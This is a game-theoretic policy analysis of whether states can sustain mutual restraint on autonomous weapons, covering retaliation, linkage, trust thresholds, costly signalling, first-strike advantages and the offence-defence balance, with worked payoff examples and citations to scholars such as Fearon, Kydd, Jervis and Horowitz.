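In a prisoner's dilemma, the threat to delegate in return is credible. Once its rival has delegated, a state gets −2 by doing the same and −6 by holding back, so it would retaliate even if it had never threatened to.

The risk of an accidental war under mutual delegation supports restraint only if it is small enough that the victim would still retaliate. Raising the extra loss x makes retaliation more frightening, but once x is above 5 the game becomes chicken and the victim would rather give in. A rival that knows this can ignore the threat of retaliation.

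A threat to retaliate forever may also be hard to believe, because after a violation both sides would do better to return to restraint, with a payoff of 0, than to keep losing 2 in each round. A state that expects to be forgiven has less reason not to cheat. A threat to retaliate for two rounds is more believable because the victim would gain less by calling it off early.

A state that has held back in good faith may also lack a tested weapon to respond with. Oye discusses the importance of "recognition and control capabilities", roughly the ability to tell what a rival has done and to act on it. Some governments may object on principle to letting machines choose whom to kill. For them, retaliation could be worse than holding back alone, and a rival that understood this would have little to fear.

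Retaliation in kind can be proportionate in scale. If a rival hands the decision to kill to its drones at sea, a state can do the same at sea and keep humans in control elsewhere. But errors by the retaliating state's drones endanger civilians who had no part in the violation, as well as the state's own soldiers. That is a good reason to look for a non-military punishment.

### Punishment through other issues

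States can link autonomous weapons to other issues, such as trade, access to technology or another arms treaty. Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, argue that whether reciprocity works depends partly on such links and on the institutions within which states negotiate.

Adding even a small linked punishment to retaliation in kind can make restraint hold. When the chance of a decisive war is 50%, δ is 0.475 and restraint narrowly fails. Suppose a violator would also lose trade worth 0.25 in every later round. Its payoff after the breach falls from −2 to −2.25 and the threshold for δ drops to 0.47, so restraint holds.

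Replacing retaliation in kind entirely with linkage is much harder. The violator would still get 2 per round as the only side to delegate, so with δ at 0.855 the punishment would have to reduce its payoff by more than about 2.3 per round. The other state would lose 6 per round by holding back, plus whatever the sanctions cost its own economy, and would soon be tempted to delegate as well. Rivals that trade little with each other may not have enough to withhold.

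Linkage can also spread a dispute from one issue to another. Axelrod describes how, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States risked encouraging further aggression if it carried on as normal, but any large cut in cooperation could have started a cycle of retaliation. A pact on autonomous weapons could likewise collapse because of a dispute about tariffs.

Very heavy sanctions may provoke a war that ends the contest. Axelrod interprets Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor as a response to American economic sanctions intended to stop Japanese intervention in China. Japan's leaders knew that the United States was much stronger, but they chose to attack before the sanctions weakened Japan further. In the model, such pressure makes the contest less likely to continue, which lowers the δ on which restraint depends.

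### Why a long future is not enough

Even if δ is high and the punishment credible, restraint is only one possible outcome. Axelrod shows that delegating in every round is a best reply to a rival that does the same, however much the future matters. Suppose that δ is 0.855 and that each state chooses once, at the outset, between delegating in every round and retaliation, which means holding back until the other delegates and then delegating permanently. If both choose retaliation, both keep holding back and each gets 0 in total. If both always delegate, each gets −13.8. If they choose differently, the state that always delegates gets −9.8 and the one that retaliates gets −17.8. These totals are in the order R > T > P > S, so the choice between the two strategies is a stag hunt, and each state has to judge how likely the other is to hold back.

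## If it is a stag hunt, how much must each side trust the other?

Rivals can face a stag hunt in a single encounter as well as through repeated dealings. For example, if the accident cost a is 5 and the other numbers keep their starting values, the payoffs are T = −1, R = 0, P = −5 and S = −6.

Mutual restraint and mutual delegation are then both stable. A state delegates here only because it expects its rival to, so two states that both prefer mutual restraint can still end up with a payoff of −5 each if each fears the other will delegate.

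*Causes of War*, a survey of game-theoretic research, describes the First World War as a common example (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024). On this reading, the great powers mobilised in 1914 because each feared that waiting would let its enemy strike a decisive blow. But the historian Fritz Fischer argued in 1967 that Germany had wanted to expand, in which case fear alone does not explain the war. The debate that followed shows how hard it is to judge a state's motives, even decades later.

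### The trust threshold

Let q be the probability, in one state's judgement, that its rival will restrain. On average, restraint then brings qR + (1 − q)S and delegation brings qT + (1 − q)P. Restraint is at least as good when

q ≥ (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

A state loses R − T by delegating when its rival restrains, and P − S by restraining when its rival delegates. With a = 5, both losses are 1, so a state should restrain if it thinks its rival is at least as likely to restrain as to delegate. The next table changes one part of the payoffs at a time, and the game remains a stag hunt in every row.

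| Change | R − T | P − S | Lowest q for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 5) | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sole-restrainer loss l from 6 to 10 | 1 | 5 | 5/6 |
| Sole-restrainer loss l from 6 to 60 | 1 | 55 | 55/56 |
| General benefit m from 1 to 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3/4 |
| Penalty n from 0 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Extra loss x from 1 to 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Accident cost a from 5 to 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1/4 |

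Restraint requires much more trust when the loss l is large. When l is 60, a state needs to be about 98% sure that its rival will show restraint. A larger extra loss x reduces the trust required, because it makes delegation a worse option for a state that fears its rival will delegate.

The formula also applies to the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each state chooses at the outset between permanent delegation and retaliation. With δ at 0.855, the threshold is about 29%. A state benefits in every round if it is right to trust its rival. If it is wrong, it loses an extra 4 in the first round and then retaliates.

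Mutual restraint requires trust on both sides. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) model a security dilemma in which each player may be "normal", with stag hunt preferences, or "bad", always taking the aggressive action. If either player thinks the other is sufficiently likely to be bad, both end up in conflict, even if both are normal.

Suppose l is 10 and state B thinks there is a 20% chance that state A will always delegate. B can then be at most 80% confident that A will restrain, which is less than the 5/6 it needs, so B delegates. If A knows of B's suspicion, it delegates too, even if it is sure that B would prefer mutual restraint.

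### Risk dominance

Game theorists call the safer of two equilibria risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the equilibrium whose move does better on average against a rival equally likely to restrain or delegate. With a = 5 and l = 6, both moves average −3 against such a rival, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. With l = 10, restraint averages −5 and delegation still averages −3, so mutual delegation is risk-dominant, although both states would still do better if both held back.

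Risk dominance does not by itself predict what states will do. Two governments with good reason to trust each other could keep restraining themselves even with l = 10. Risk dominance matters more when governments are unsure of the payoffs. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) describes a result by the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, who assumed that each player sees the true payoffs with a small error. Under certain conditions, each player then chooses whichever move is risk-dominant in the game it thinks it sees. The result requires the two players' estimates to be closely related, as they might be if two armed forces ran separate tests of similar drones.

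### How a small doubt can spread

In Baliga and Sjöström's own model, the uncertainty instead arises because each government knows its own cost of building a new weapon but not its rival's. Two states decide at the same time whether to build. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that builds incurs a cost c, which can be financial, political or moral, and gains μ if its rival does not build. A state that doesn't build loses d if its rival does.

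If c is below μ, a state builds no matter what it expects its rival to do. When μ is small, such states are rare, so the game two states actually face is almost always a stag hunt. Even so, the small chance that a rival is such a state can be enough to make every state build.

The payoff model used so far can show how, with the accident cost a taking the place of c. Suppose each government knows its own a, but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anywhere between 3.9 and 5.9. There is a 5% chance that the rival's a is below 4, in which case the rival will always delegate.

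If a state expects its rival to delegate with probability p, it does better to delegate itself when its own a is below 4 + 2p. At p = 5%, the cut-off is 4.1, and 10% of possible rivals fall below it. Each state should therefore expect delegation with a probability of 10%, which raises the cut-off to 4.2 and the share to 15%. Each further step of the reasoning adds another five percentage points, until every state delegates. Even a state whose a is 5.9 delegates, though it would have restrained if it had seen slightly more than a 5% chance that its rival would.

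The chain can break if the possible costs are distributed differently. Suppose there is still a 5% chance that the rival's cost, a, is below 4, but otherwise it lies between 5 and 5.9. The cut-off again rises to 4.1, but no state has a cost just above 4, so no other state gives up restraint. States with a cost of 5 or more can restrain, since each is 95% sure that its rival will.

Baliga and Sjöström call the general test the multiplier condition. Let F(c) be the probability that the rival's cost is c or lower. The condition holds if F(c) × d ≥ c for every possible cost c, which roughly means that any state would build if it expected all states with lower costs to build. When it holds, both states always build for any μ above zero, however small. When it fails and μ is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which states sometimes hold back.

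This result requires the two states' costs to be private, independent of each other, and uncertain enough for the chain to have no gaps. If one government's cost were common knowledge, fear could not spread in this way, so openness on one side might be enough to stop it.

The model also assumes that every state would build if it were sure that its rival would. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that the rival would refuse on principle to delegate, and that otherwise its value of a is spread between 3.9 and 5.9 as before. The chain then stops when the probability of delegation reaches 45%, because every government knows that its rival may be one that will never delegate.

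### When talk can help

Baliga and Sjöström find that in such a situation, talk can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero, even when messages are non-binding and don't directly affect either side's payoffs. This is surprising because every state, whatever its own plans, wants its rival to hold back and so has a reason to sound peaceful.

In the model's equilibrium, states send one of two messages, "Dove" or "Hawk". States with high costs of building weapons say "Dove" and mean it. States with very low costs also say "Dove", but they plan to build anyway. States with fairly low costs say "Hawk", because they most want to know what the other side will do so they can match it. If both say "Hawk", neither builds. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both build. If both say "Dove", only states with very low costs build.

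The messages work because the states with fairly low costs reveal themselves. This leaves a gap in the costs of those that say "Dove", which stops fear of the most aggressive states from spreading. A sincere dove will occasionally trust a liar and suffer the full loss d, but it accepts the risk because liars are rare.

Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler as an example of an insincere dove. He signed the 1935 naval agreement, which limited Germany's fleet to 35% of Britain's, without intending to keep it. They suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union may both have been sincere when they signed the 1963 test ban treaty.

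The result depends on very few states being determined to build and on both sides reading the messages the same way. There is always another equilibrium in which both sides ignore the messages. Talk cannot help if the game is known to be a prisoner's dilemma. Diplomatic meetings on autonomous weapons could therefore calm governments that are merely afraid of each other, but could not by themselves restrain a government that wants to be the only one to delegate.

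### Costly reassurance

A state can try to prove its intentions by doing something that a less trustworthy state would be unwilling to do. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the best-known model of this idea, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes and tests. In this model, each of two states is either benign, with stag hunt preferences, or hostile, with prisoner's dilemma preferences. They meet twice, and the first meeting can have lower or higher stakes than the second. After the first meeting, each state revises its view of the other.

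If little is at stake in the first meeting, a hostile state will cooperate in order to exploit its rival later, so cooperating does not show that a state is benign. If too much is at stake, even a benign state will not take the risk. Between these extremes, only benign states cooperate, so two of them can recognise each other. Kydd concludes that such a range always exists, however little the two states trust each other at first, but that states with less trust have to start with smaller stakes.

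In the payoff model, suppose a benign state has an accident cost of 5 and a hostile one has an accident cost of 2. Each side thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other is benign. Without a first step, both would delegate, because a benign state holds back only if it thinks that chance is at least 50%. Now suppose the two sides first meet over something worth a fraction α of the full stakes, such as one sector of a long border.

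A benign state that restrains in this sector gains α compared with delegating if its rival restrains too, and loses α if its rival delegates. A hostile state that restrains loses 2α or 4α, depending on what its rival does. When states consider both meetings, only benign ones restrain in the first if α is between about 0.11 and 0.63. Below 0.11, a hostile state would also restrain, to appear benign. Above 0.63, a benign state would find restraint too risky.

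These fractions compare the first step with what comes later. A step worth half of the later stakes would be convincing. But if the later stakes turned out to be ten times as large, the same step would be only 5% of them, and a hostile state would take it too. If governments expect autonomous weapons to become far more useful, restraint today is weaker evidence of what they will do in ten years.

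### What a human-control policy can signal

A government might announce that a human will decide on every attack. It gives up nothing by making this promise, but the promise is more convincing if the government would lose an ally or an election by breaking it.

A published doctrine is better evidence of a state's intentions if its armed forces spend money and effort following it, for example by training enough operators and buying radio links that resist jamming. Even then, a state that planned to switch to autonomous weapons later might think the expense worthwhile to keep its rival calm.

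Limits on deployment come closer to Kydd's signal because they make a hostile state give up an advantage it could use now. A state might keep autonomous weapons out of a disputed strait. Keeping them away from a quiet border would prove little, and giving them up everywhere at once might be too dangerous. The rival would also have to verify that the state was respecting the limit, which is difficult when autonomy depends on software.

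The 2024 survey by Baliga and Sjöström includes a version in which the signal is perfect. States first decide whether to mobilise, and only those that have mobilised can attack. If determined aggressors are rare enough, some states that want peace will choose not to mobilise, although this may lead to military disaster if the rival is a determined aggressor. For autonomous weapons, the closest equivalent to not mobilising would be keeping a force with no weapons that can attack on their own.

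Once not mobilising signals peaceful intentions, mobilising looks hostile, and two states that mobilise only out of caution end up at war. Likewise, if many states adopted strict human-control policies, rivals might see a state's refusal as hostile even if its reasons were harmless, such as disagreement over the wording.

A rival can misread a signal as well as an incident. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that the resulting conflict can become permanent if the sender does not know its signal was misread, because the two sides then disagree about what has happened. Kydd had argued that conflicts between two states that want only security are probably a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that when states deal with each other repeatedly, such conflicts can remain fairly likely even if mistakes are very rare. It would therefore help if a government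 that thought it had seen an autonomous attack told its rival before responding.

### Where signals fail

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the theory of costly signals to a more extreme case. They ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it seemed about to build AI powerful enough to threaten their survival. By "restraint" they mean deciding not to use this power against other states, rather than keeping a human decision in each attack.

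They propose several measures that the United States could start on soon:

- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave
- appointing officials with a record of restraint
- strengthening oversight of secret weapons programmes
- giving Congress more say over first strikes

They doubt that any of these would be enough alone but think that several together might be. They also suggest updating the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but warn that rivals could take the change as a sign of new American capabilities and speed up their own work.

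Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas would penalize the United States for breaking a promise or prevent it from doing so. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. It could also build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or systems that automatically disable important military assets after an American first strike. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to these measures today.

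In the model, money spent in advance is a poor signal of restraint. An aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack by its rivals, so it would spend the same amount and wait. A penalty for breaking a promise works only if it is at least as large as the gain, and the gain from overwhelming power could be enormous. A state that powerful might also stop caring about its reputation. Intentions can also change when new leaders take office or existing ones become more ambitious as their power grows.

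These problems are smaller for autonomous weapons because there is less to gain. With the starting numbers, a penalty slightly above 2 would remove the temptation to delegate alone. The state then does not need to prove its good motives, since even a selfish government would have a reason to keep its promise. A change of government remains a problem, though a policy written into law would be harder to reverse than a minister's statement.

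### Confidence without certainty

Offensive realists, such as John Mearsheimer, object that a state can never be certain of another's intentions and must therefore prepare for the worst. The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow. With a = 5, a state should restrain even if it thinks there is a 49% chance that its rival will delegate. The threshold comes close to certainty only when a state would lose vastly more by restraining alone than by delegating needlessly.

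Patell and Guest make a similar point about their own case. A rival might doubt that AI can provide overwhelming power, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. If the rival gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it held, it would put the chance of all three at one in eight. A modest signal might then be enough to keep it from attacking.

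People may still need more reassurance than the theory implies. Yoder and Haynes had 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round game for small sums of money. The computer assigned each player a benign or hostile role and told both players how likely the other was to be benign. As Kydd's model predicts, benign pairs cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when the first round was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much.

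However, cooperation was much rarer than predicted, and initial trust mattered more. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even with intermediate stakes. Students playing for a dollar differ from governments facing a war, but their task was easier in one respect because they knew the payoffs and the exact odds. The results suggest that states would do better to start with small, visible limits while they still trust each other somewhat than to wait for a crisis.

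## How do the advantages of acting first affect restraint?

Trust is hardest to keep in a crisis when each side believes it would gain by moving before the other. Writers on autonomous weapons use the term "first-mover advantage" for three different kinds of gain. A state may gain by reacting faster once fighting has begun, by striking first in a war, or by fielding a weapon before its rival. Evidence for one of these advantages is often not evidence for the others.

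| Advantage | Example | Where it enters the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting faster | A drone fires before a remote pilot could approve the shot | g for a side that has it alone, l for a side that lacks it |
| Striking first | A surprise attack destroys aircraft on the ground | g and l if only one side has weapons suited to it, x if both do |
| Fielding first | A state has swarms two years before its rival | g and l, for as long as the lead lasts |

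### Reacting faster

A drone under human control has to send pictures to its operator and wait for an order. According to Altmann and Sauer, people can stay involved only where a radio delay of up to a few seconds, plus a few minutes of thought, would not lead to defeat. An autonomous drone therefore has an advantage over a remotely piloted one, which disappears if both are autonomous.

Robert Work was talking about this kind of speed in March 2016, when he said that the United States might have to rethink its own restraint if a rival delegated authority to machines. In that competition, he said, "we'll have to make decisions on how we can best compete", and he admitted that the Pentagon had not fully worked out its answer. Altmann and Sauer report that he also expected the race for speed to end in the delegation of lethal authority.

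Work's worry is about l, the loss to the slower side, so it does not show that the United States would gain by delegating alone. He also expected authoritarian governments to delegate for a reason unrelated to speed. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, quotes him as predicting in 2015 that they would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they do not trust their own people. A government that believes this about its rival will think the rival unlikely to show restraint, and may delegate even in a stag hunt.

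Leys illustrates the need for speed with the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends American warships against missiles. He concludes that faster warfare gives states an incentive to develop autonomous weapons first and ask strategic questions later. The Phalanx only weakly supports that conclusion, because it protects a ship regardless of which navy bought such a gun first or whether a human approved the incoming missile's launch. Its value therefore counts mostly toward m, the benefit of delegation whatever the rival does.

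### Fielding first

A state's gain from fielding a weapon first depends on how long its lead lasts. Suppose it delegates and its rival follows after a fraction λ (lambda) of the period that both governments care about. The first state gets T until then and P afterwards, averaging λT + (1 − λ)P. With the starting numbers this is 4λ − 2, so going first beats mutual restraint only if the lead lasts more than half the period.

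Altmann and Sauer expect any lead in autonomous weapons to be short, because autonomy is mostly software, which rivals can copy or steal. They note that the number of countries with armed drones rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016. Over those fifteen years, however, the leaders kept an advantage over most of the world. Leys expects autonomous weapons to spread slowly, because those good enough to matter against the United States will be too complex for all but the most advanced armed forces to build. Both views may be right, because a lead could be short between two great powers and long over everyone else.

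Even a short lead would matter if a state could use it to win a war before its rival caught up. But showing that this is possible would take evidence about how the weapons perform in a surprise attack, which a head start alone does not provide.

### Opposing swarms in a crisis

A first-strike advantage can exist without autonomy. During the Cold War, missiles that each carried several warheads greatly increased the fear of a first strike, even though people controlled them. For a pact on autonomous weapons, the issue is whether delegating control to machines makes striking first more attractive.

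Altmann and Sauer argue that the advantage of acting first weakens restraint. Their main example is a crisis between two states that both have swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate among themselves. Each government thinks war is possible and moves its swarm close to the other's. At that distance, the software has only a split second after the first sign of an attack to evade or counter-attack. If it waits, the enemy may destroy the swarm first, so each side has a reason to program its drones to fire at the first sign of danger.

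An attack by a swarm of autonomous weapons leaves no time for a human to check the warning, so a false alarm could start a battle between two swarms. In the Cold War, ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, and officers used the time to discover that several warnings of nuclear attack were false.

Altmann and Sauer note that this danger would not arise against a rival without autonomous weapons. It therefore makes the outcome in which both sides have them worse, which makes a pact more valuable but does not reduce the temptation to be the only one to break it.

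Altmann and Sauer also argue that autonomous swarms create a strong incentive for a deliberate first attack. Swarms put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk, may be cheap, and can come from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer concede that none of these features would change military decisions much by itself, so their argument depends on the combination. The smallest drones could carry only a few hundred grams, but that might be enough to kill a leader or damage the antennas, sensors and air intakes that nuclear forces depend on.

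Such attacks would raise g and l as well as x. If g rises from 3 to 5 and x from 1 to 4, T becomes 4 and P becomes −5. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the weight δ needed to sustain restraint is then 4/9, or about 0.44, slightly below the original 0.5, because fear of the damage two swarms might do to each other more than offsets the larger temptation. That fear sustains restraint only if the victim survives to retaliate, which a surprise attack is meant to prevent.

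The swarm example depends partly on how close the swarms are, which governments could change. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres in ten seconds but takes almost 17 minutes to cover 30 kilometres, about the flight time of some ballistic missiles. Altmann and Sauer discuss an agreement between the leading powers to limit or prevent encounters between swarms and to rule out attacks on nuclear weapons, but they doubt that any state with such weapons would accept the loss of capability. A minimum distance in one disputed strait would reduce capability much less than a general rule.

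The other step is the pressure to use the swarm before losing it. Altmann and Sauer describe swarms as cheap, disposable and resilient, so they should survive a first strike better than a few expensive aircraft could. The pressure would be stronger if the swarm depended on something the enemy could destroy at once, such as a mother ship or a command post. Research by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, which Grauer (2020) reviews in *Article Review 137*, supports this distinction. She argues that crises are especially unstable when armed forces rely on vulnerable, centralised information networks, and more stable when both sides' networks are dispersed.

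### When no peaceful bargain can hold

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, compares states that would gain by striking first to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. With no sheriff to protect them, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot retaliate.

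Fearon then works out how large a first-strike advantage has to be to cause this problem. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, such as a piece of territory, and a peaceful settlement would give A a share y and B the rest. Let w₁ be A's chance of winning a war if A strikes first, and w₂ be A's chance if B strikes first. The winner takes everything, and war costs A cA and B cB. Both states care only about their average payoff.

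By attacking, A can expect w₁ − cA, so it keeps the peace only if y is larger than that. B can expect 1 − w₂ − cB by attacking, so it keeps the peace only if 1 − y is larger, which means that y must be below w₂ + cB. A share that satisfies both states exists only if w₁ − cA is smaller than w₂ + cB, or

w₁ − w₂ < cA + cB.

The left side is the difference that striking first makes to A's chance of winning. A peaceful bargain can hold only if the combined costs of war are larger than that difference. The next table shows three cases with illustrative numbers.

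| w₁ | w₂ | Difference | Cost to each side | A's share must be above | A's share must be below | Can a bargain hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.475 | 0.525 | Yes |
| 0.575 | 0.425 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.475 | No |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | No |

In the last two rows, both states would still do better with an equal split than with a war that each had an even chance of winning. But neither can rely on the split, because each would do even better by agreeing to it and then attacking. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It arises here without any misunderstanding, since both states know all the numbers.

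*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why negotiating is risky in this situation. A state that makes an offer gives up its chance to strike first and hands that chance to its rival, so deciding to negotiate shifts power to the other side. In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and if both states are patient enough, no bargain holds once the difference exceeds d/(1 − d). If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the limit is 0.25.

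Autonomous weapons could affect both sides of Fearon's condition. They would lower the cost of war if they replaced soldiers (second row of the table), and they would increase the difference if swarms made surprise attacks more effective (third row). Two states might then be able to settle a dispute if both showed restraint but not if both delegated. The expected cost of the resulting wars is part of x.

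A faster reaction can also shift the bargain in one state's favor. Suppose that A alone delegates and its chance of winning rises by 0.1 whichever side strikes first. In the first row, the shares for A that both states would accept rise from 0.475–0.525 to 0.575–0.625. A bargain remains possible, but B has to give up about a tenth of the prize. Even without a war, A's gain is part of g and B's concession is part of l.

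A state may also start a war because it expects a rival to field a weapon first, which scholars call preventive war. Fearon points out that the weakening state may fight because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival was stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In Powell's model, a patient state fights now if the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d), the same limit as for a first strike. Powell assumes that the shift is permanent. A state that expects to copy the weapon within a few years has much less reason to fight.

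Fearon also warns that "offensive advantage" has several meanings. If attacking is cheaper than defending but the chances of winning stay the same, some bargain always remains possible, though the range is narrower. If a new weapon makes total victory and total defeat both more likely, states that care most about survival may become more cautious. Showing a commitment problem therefore requires evidence that a state's chance of winning depends heavily on who strikes first, not just evidence that drones make attacks cheap or wars more decisive.

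Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been large enough to rule out every bargain. European leaders in July 1914 believed this advantage was extremely large, yet they had lived in peace with the same military technology until then. They began to worry about losing the first strike only late in the crisis, and they weighed this against the political disadvantages of appearing to be the aggressor. He thinks that first-strike advantages more often narrow the range of possible bargains and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

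He is also sceptical of the stag hunt version, in which each state would attack only if it expected the other to. He argues that two states that wanted the same outcome could simply talk. This is convincing if both know each other's payoffs, but less so if each suspects that the other might be one of the few states that would attack anyway, which is the fear that Baliga and Sjöström modelled.

### Would leaders give up control?

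The case for a first-strike advantage assumes that governments would trust their machines with the decision. Horowitz doubted this in a 2019 article, *When Speed Kills*. According to Grauer's summary, Horowitz accepted that the speed of autonomous weapons could encourage first strikes, but argued that leaders might hesitate because they could not be sure how reliable their own weapons were or how the enemy had programmed its weapons to respond.

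Fairly modest doubts about a surprise attack can be enough to let a bargain hold. In the third row of the table, striking first makes a difference of 0.25 and no bargain holds. If each side thinks its surprise attack has a one in five chance of going so badly that the attacker ends up as if the enemy had struck first, A's chance of winning is 0.575 if it attacks first and 0.425 if B does. The difference falls to 0.15, and a bargain can hold again.

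Such doubts may not last. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that people often expect too much of a new technology at first. Disappointment and accidents can then make them trust it less than it deserves, until experience brings their expectations into line with what it can do. Early enthusiasm could lead a government to overrate its first strike, while long experience with reliable weapons would remove the doubt that held it back.

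Horowitz's other argument, which would apply even if leaders trusted the technology, is that they want to keep their freedom to act in a conflict so that they can control how far it escalates. He is writing about nuclear weapons, for which the United States declared in 2022 that it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. If leaders value control as highly in conventional war, losing it harms even a state that delegates alone. That harm is part of a and, if large enough, turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

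Leaders might fear that they could not credibly promise to stop fighting if they could not stop their own weapons, as happens in one of Leys's fictional scenarios. The United States and China fight briefly in the South China Sea, and each destroys many of the other's communication satellites. Before losing contact, the United States has sent out autonomous submersibles with orders to sink Chinese warships. Two weeks later the two sides agree to a ceasefire, but one of the submersibles, which cannot receive the news, sinks a cruiser. American officials admit that they cannot recall the others, and China breaks off the talks.

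Horowitz expects that a state's temptation to automate will depend mainly on its confidence in its second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons it could still use to retaliate after an attack. A state that is sure of them doesn't need to respond within seconds. In Fearon's condition, reliable retaliation makes war more damaging for the attacker, which leaves more room for a bargain. Horowitz thinks that states with more vulnerable forces, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, might find automation more attractive.

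Autonomous systems could weaken states' confidence that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Altmann and Sauer worry that underwater drones will help find and track submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Horowitz replies that real-time tracking at sea would require a very large number of sensors and better batteries and electronics. He adds that a mobile missile launcher on land may have moved by the time a strike arrives. He presents this as an argument about current technology, and faster progress could change his conclusion.

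He also acknowledges that there is too little evidence to settle the matter, and he presents the opposite case. If conventional war becomes so fast that a government could lose before it had time to think, the government might prepare to launch nuclear weapons on warning or give local commanders advance permission to use them. But software that detects a launch sooner could give leaders more time to decide.

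The argument about second-strike forces is weaker for most weapons a pact would cover. A government may be certain it could retaliate after a nuclear attack and still fear losing a border post or a squadron of ships in the first minutes of a clash. Its rival would not believe a threat to answer such a loss with nuclear weapons. Secure nuclear forces are therefore a better reason to expect human control over nuclear decisions than over drones at a disputed border.

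### When automatic defence removes the reward

Fast machines can also make a first strike less useful. If a defender's guns and interceptors destroy most of an attack on arrival, the attacker gains little from surprise. This holds only if the defences protect the forces that would retaliate and can stop as many weapons as the enemy is likely to send. Altmann and Sauer point out that armed forces are developing swarms partly to overwhelm automatic defences. If a defence runs out of ammunition after the first wave, the attacker keeps most of the advantage of striking first.

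Suppose again that a side's chance of winning is 0.25 higher if it strikes first than if it is struck first, and that each side loses 0.1 by going to war. If A installs defences that raise its chance of winning after a surprise attack from 0.375 to 0.475, the difference falls to 0.15 and a bargain can hold. A can now insist on a share of between 0.525 and 0.575. B has to accept less than half because A is safer, but it no longer gains enough from a surprise attack to break the agreement.

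The result changes if the same defences also protect A when A attacks. They might shoot down the weapons B retaliates with, and raise A's chance of winning after its own first strike from 0.625 to 0.725. The difference is then 0.25 again, and no bargain holds. Missile defence raised a similar concern in the Cold War, and the superpowers agreed to limit it.

An exemption for automatic defences can make a pact on autonomous weapons more stable, provided the defences stay with what they protect. Short-range guns around an airfield or missile base meet this condition, but the same guns on a warship may not, because the ship can carry them into an attack.

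## How does the balance between offence and defence affect restraint?

Defences that blunt a surprise attack also make restraint safer in peacetime, because a state that can protect itself loses less if its rival delegates decisions to autonomous weapons. This follows from Jervis's general argument about arms in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

### Jervis's four cases

In Jervis's definition, attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. One way to measure this is to ask how much a state must spend to offset each extra dollar that its rival spends on forces that could attack. (Jervis also asks whether it pays to strike first with existing forces, which later writers often treat as a separate matter.)

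Suppose a state can offset each dollar of its rival's spending with 50 cents. If one state spends an extra $100 million, its rival can restore its security with $50 million. The first state then responds with $25 million, and the build-up dies out after about $200 million in total. If it took $1.50 to offset a dollar, each response would be larger than the one before and the race would continue.

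The danger also depends on whether forces that protect a state can be used to attack. If they cannot, a state can make itself safer without frightening its neighbours. Combining the two conditions gives four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: even states that want peace behave like aggressors | Each side's arms worry the other, but both can be fairly safe |
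| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | States can arm without threatening anyone, but aggression may still pay | Doubly stable: defence is cheap, and preparing to attack gives warning |

Jervis thinks that most periods of history come closest to the top right. Before 1914, European leaders thought they were near the top left, but he argues that the technology of the time belonged in the bottom right, since trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. The leaders' mistaken belief was enough to encourage arms races and a rush to mobilise.

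Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that a larger offensive advantage is not always worse. In their model, two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is strong and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterring an attack then takes very large forces. When attack is overwhelmingly strong, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. Improving very weak defences could therefore leave both states worse off if attack still had a moderate advantage.

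### What the balance does to the payoffs

Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when a state loses less by being exploited (l in the payoff model) and gains less by exploiting others (g). The next table starts from the stag hunt with an accident cost of 5.

| Change | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a = 5) | −1 | 0 | −5 | −6 | Stag hunt |
| l from 6 to 4 | −1 | 0 | −5 | −4 | Restraint is dominant |
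| g from 3 to 5 | 1 | 0 | −5 | −6 | Prisoner's dilemma |
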